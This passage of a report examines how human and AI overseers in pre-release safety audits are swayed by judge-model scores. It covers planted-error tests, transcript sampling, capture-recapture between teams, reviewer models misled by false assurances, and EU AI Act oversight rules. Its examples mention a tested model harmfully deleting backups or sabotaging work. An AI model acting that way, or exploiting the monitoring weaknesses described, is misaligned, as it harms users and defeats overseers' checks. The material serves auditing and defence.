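Measuring over-reliance also requires a comparable group of overseers who look for the same 20 errors without seeing the scores. If they caught 17, the scores would account for three of the first group's six misses, although a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

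The catch rate depends heavily on which errors the organisation plants. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of apparent typing mistakes but only 31% of the hardest errors. At those rates, overseers would catch about 14 of 20 planted errors if 15 were easy and five were hard, but only about nine if 15 were hard and five were easy. An organisation that planted mostly easy errors could therefore report a 70% catch rate even if its overseers missed most of the assistant's real mistakes.

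Overseers may also learn to recognise the planted errors. A doctored score may contradict the judge model's written reasons, and an invented transcript may be shorter or tidier than a real one. Once overseers know these signs, their catch rate rises but the audit doesn't improve. The organisation can check for this by asking someone who hasn't seen the list of planted errors to tell them from genuine ones. If that person does much better than chance, the planted errors are too obvious.

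The judge model's past mistakes make more realistic planted errors than invented ones do. But the organisation only knows about the mistakes that somebody eventually found, so even these are probably easier to catch than the ones nobody found. It is therefore safer to treat the share of planted errors that overseers catch as an upper limit on the share of unfamiliar errors they would catch.

Planting errors could also improve overseers' performance. The EDPS recommends including examples of system failures in training, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. In Manzey and colleagues' simulation, students who saw the aid fail early were also less likely to accept its wrong diagnosis later. But the students had a small, fixed set of readings to check, so the benefit may be smaller for someone reading long transcripts.

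### Reading what the assistant did not flag

Lawyers face a similar problem when software sorts millions of documents for a court case. They cannot read everything the software set aside as irrelevant, so they read a random sample to estimate how much relevant material the software missed. An auditor can do the same with transcripts that the judge model scored as harmless.

A random sample with no failures doesn't rule out many failures among the remaining transcripts. If 1% of the unflagged transcripts contained a failure, or 1,000 in 100,000, a random sample of 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time. If n randomly sampled transcripts contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failure-free transcripts, or 1,000 hours of reading at two minutes each.

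That calculation assumes that the reader recognises every failure in the sample. The catch rate for planted errors can correct for this if the planted errors resemble the real failures. If the reader catches 14 out of 20 planted errors, or 70%, the limit rises from 1,000 failures to about 1,400. At 48%, the bottom of the interval for that catch rate, the limit is about 2,100.

In a smaller audit, the sample covers more of the material but can still miss failures. If Bowman had read 300 of his 2,100 transcripts at random and found no sabotage, as many as 19 transcripts could have contained some. Reading the 300 would have taken about ten hours, five times as long as his whole session.

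Auditors can learn more from the same effort by deciding which failures worry them most and sampling the transcripts where those failures could occur. Suppose the target deleted files in 2,000 of the 100,000 unflagged transcripts. If auditors check a random 300 of those 2,000 and find no harmful deletions, then probably no more than about 20 of the 2,000 contain one. The sample would not set a limit on failures in the other 98,000. A program should find the deletions from the record of tool calls, because a judge model that overlooks a harmful deletion might also leave it out of a summary.

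The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It warns that sampling usually finds errors after the decisions have taken effect, when people may already have been harmed. This is less of a problem before a model is released, because a failure found in the sample can still stop the release. But sampling cannot reveal a fault that none of the tests triggered.

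### A separate team without the assistant

To learn what the tests left out, the organisation can ask a second team to look for faults without the assistant, its seed instructions or the first team's findings. Comparing the two teams' lists also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then see what share of the next catch is already marked.

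Suppose an unassisted team finds 20 faults, an assisted team finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The assisted team has found 12 of the other team's 20, or 60%. If it found 60% of all faults, there must be 30 / 0.6 = 50. In general,

estimated total = (first team's faults × second team's faults) / faults found by both

which here is 20 × 30 / 12 = 50. The teams have found 38 different faults between them, so about 12 remain.

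Now suppose the unassisted team saw the assistant's list of hypotheses before starting, anchored on it, and found 18 of the same faults as the other team. The estimate falls to 20 × 30 / 18, or about 33. Because of the anchoring, the teams have found only 32 different faults, six fewer than before, but by this estimate just one remains, so the search looks almost complete.

Even independent teams tend to underestimate the total number of faults, because some faults are easier to find than others. Suppose a model has 45 faults, 25 easy and 20 hard, and each team finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each team finds 22 faults, including about 16 that both find, so together they find about 28. The formula gives a total of about 30, which would leave about two undiscovered. In fact, about 17 remain, almost all of them hard.

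The estimate is also imprecise. Even if every assumption holds, the 95% interval for the total in the example with 12 shared faults runs from 38, the number already found, to about 61. The teams have to agree on what counts as the same fault. One might report that the model deletes backups, and the other that it tidies up too aggressively after finishing a task. Whether these count as one fault or two would change the estimate by about four.

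A large estimate from the formula is a good reason to keep looking, since anchoring and hard-to-find faults both make the formula underestimate. A small estimate offers little reassurance unless the organisation can show that the teams worked separately and that the faults were about equally easy to find.

The eight faults that only the unassisted team found may be more useful than the estimate, because auditors can look for what they have in common. If most of them appeared only in long conversations, for example, the assistant's test cases may have been too short. A single such fault can be informative even when the two teams are too small for the formula.

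The second team should be people who haven't worked with the assistant on this target. Participants in Vicente and Matute's experiments kept making some of an AI's mistakes after the researchers removed it, so switching the assistant off for the same people may not be enough. A full second search would be slow, and many organisations could probably run one only for a few important hypotheses or an occasional model.

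### A second AI as the reviewer

A cheaper option is to have another AI model check the first one's work. But the two models may share a blind spot, and the reviewer may be swayed by what it reads. Two studies from 2026 tested the second risk on AI models rather than people and found different kinds of error.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models review an AI's restaurant recommendations. Each request listed several requirements, such as good food, good service and a low price. The recommendation either met all of them or broke exactly one, and when it broke one, the models could always see a customer review that exposed the error. Across 19 tasks, the researchers varied how much the models were told about how the AI had reached its answer, from nothing to a detailed account. In the most elaborate account, the AI claimed to have double-checked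 the requirement that a wrong recommendation broke.

The false claims of checking rarely fooled the reviewers, who rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations whatever the account contained. In 98% of those rejections, they named the requirement that the recommendation had broken. But detailed accounts made some reviewers reject correct recommendations too. The worst-affected model rejected 58% of correct recommendations without an account and 96% with the most detailed one. Across all five models, each step towards more detail raised the odds of a wrongful rejection by about 44%.

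Reviewers wrongly rejected work partly because they often couldn't tell which restaurant a customer review described. Labelling the reviews sharply reduced these errors, but the susceptible models still rejected more correct work as the accounts grew longer. The effect was concentrated in three open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the two frontier models in the study, barely changed.

All five reviewers would have scored as nearly perfect on a test that used only planted errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer rejects all 50 along with 96% of the correct ones. Only about 5% of its 962 rejections are justified, so a person would have to recheck nearly everything. The result is weak evidence about errors that are harder to see, because the contrary evidence was short and always on screen.

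The other study involved a harder task. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to find security flaws in C and C++ code with notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. They used 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. Some notes were true, while others falsely described a missing safety check as present or a check added by the repair as missing. The models had the code, so they could have checked either claim.

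False assurances did more harm than false warnings. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered detection of real flaws by 11 points in one model and by 13 to 19 points in four of seven others. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy, and often raised it, because the model searched for the check and found it. In the mammography results, missing marks similarly did more harm than wrong ones, although the AI models may behave this way for different reasons.

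Telling a model to be careful did not reliably help. In an early trial with 30 pairs, giving one model the analyser's facts as a checklist cut the number of pairs it judged correctly from 11 to five or six, because it called more functions safe after working through the list. An instruction to treat assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on one set of functions but failed on new ones. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate call, then show it the notes it had refuted. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on 300 new pairs. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

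The functions were short and the models saw each one in isolation, so these figures may not carry over to long transcripts. Liu and Gao cite other studies with conflicting results. In one study, misleading descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers. In another, misleading comments in the code had no significant effect on frontier models.

The results suggest that a second AI used in an audit should assess the transcript before it sees the judge model's verdict, as a person should. If the judge model wrote that the target "restored the backup afterwards", a separate model call could check that claim against the record of tool calls. An organisation should also test its AI reviewer with false assurances, false accusations and correct verdicts, because a model that resists one kind of error may still make another.

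### What Article 14 requires

European law addresses automation bias directly, but mainly for AI systems already in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the AI Act's rules on human oversight, which apply to high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use". High-risk systems include some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. For some biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

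As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. They start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards meant to explain how to comply were late. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, but the rest were still unfinished.

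The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also relaxed a broader duty to train staff. The original Act required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Now they must take measures to support that understanding. The stated reasons for the change include the burden on smaller companies.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 is wrong to place the duty on the provider. The provider controls the design and instructions, but the organisation using the system controls the workload, training and working conditions that also cause the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will treat the duty as a simple notification requirement. The experiments with warnings support that concern, since people who had been warned still followed a lot of bad advice.

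The duty would also be hard to enforce. A single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, and often there is no agreed right answer to compare it with. In an example from the paper, a hiring system invites 30% of women and 40% of men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% fairness threshold, but the employer may still consider the process fair, and a court would apply its own test.

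Laux and Ruschemeier also question why the Act names only one bias. Overseers may also reject good advice, and a provider worried about Article 14 could encourage them to do so. They propose that the technical standards should refer to current research on all the relevant biases. They suggest that experimentally testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators would require something so expensive for every high-risk system. Planted errors are a cheaper version of such a test, and would give a court repeated observations rather than a single decision.

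The EDPS's 2025 guidance is more practical. It does not interpret the law, and it concentrates on oversight while a system is running. Besides planted errors and sampling, it recommends regular external audits of how much people depend on a system's output and whether they would do better to judge a case before seeing it. It also suggests having two people review important decisions, either in sequence or at the same time. If they work at the same time without knowing each other's answers, they influence each other less. Two overseers who have both read the same judge model's score would still both be influenced by it.

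External audits may matter because employees have reasons to agree with their employer. The guidance describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 hiring and lending professionals. The participants were no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An overseer at an AI developer may feel similar pressure when a finding could delay a release.

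### Whether the rules reach pre-release testing

Article 14 mostly does not apply to people who test a model before its release. An auditor's judge model doesn't obviously belong to any of the high-risk categories, and Article 2(8) of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) generally excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reads it as covering activity before any deployment, even deployment inside the developer's own company. On that reading, a developer whose staff already use a model may fall under the Act before the public can use it, though Apollo notes that some uncertainties remain.

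A separate part of the Act requires testing of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Since 2 August 2025, their developers have had to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods and document attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, according to *Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the provision. A voluntary code sets out one way to comply, and its *Safety & Security Chapter* commits developers who sign it to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. EU rules therefore cover pre-release testing of these models, although the duty concerning automation bias does not extend to it.

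The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closest to addressing automation bias in its glossary definition of "internal validity". The code asks for evaluations with this property, meaning that their results are as accurate as possible and free of flaws in method. Developers might demonstrate this by, for example, inspecting transcripts in detail and avoiding bias in labels, particularly those from human annotators. The code's examples of how to avoid such bias are blinding the annotators and reporting how often they agree. Hiding the judge model's scores from annotators would be a form of blinding. Reporting agreement would not reveal automation bias, because annotators who copy from the same assistant agree more often.
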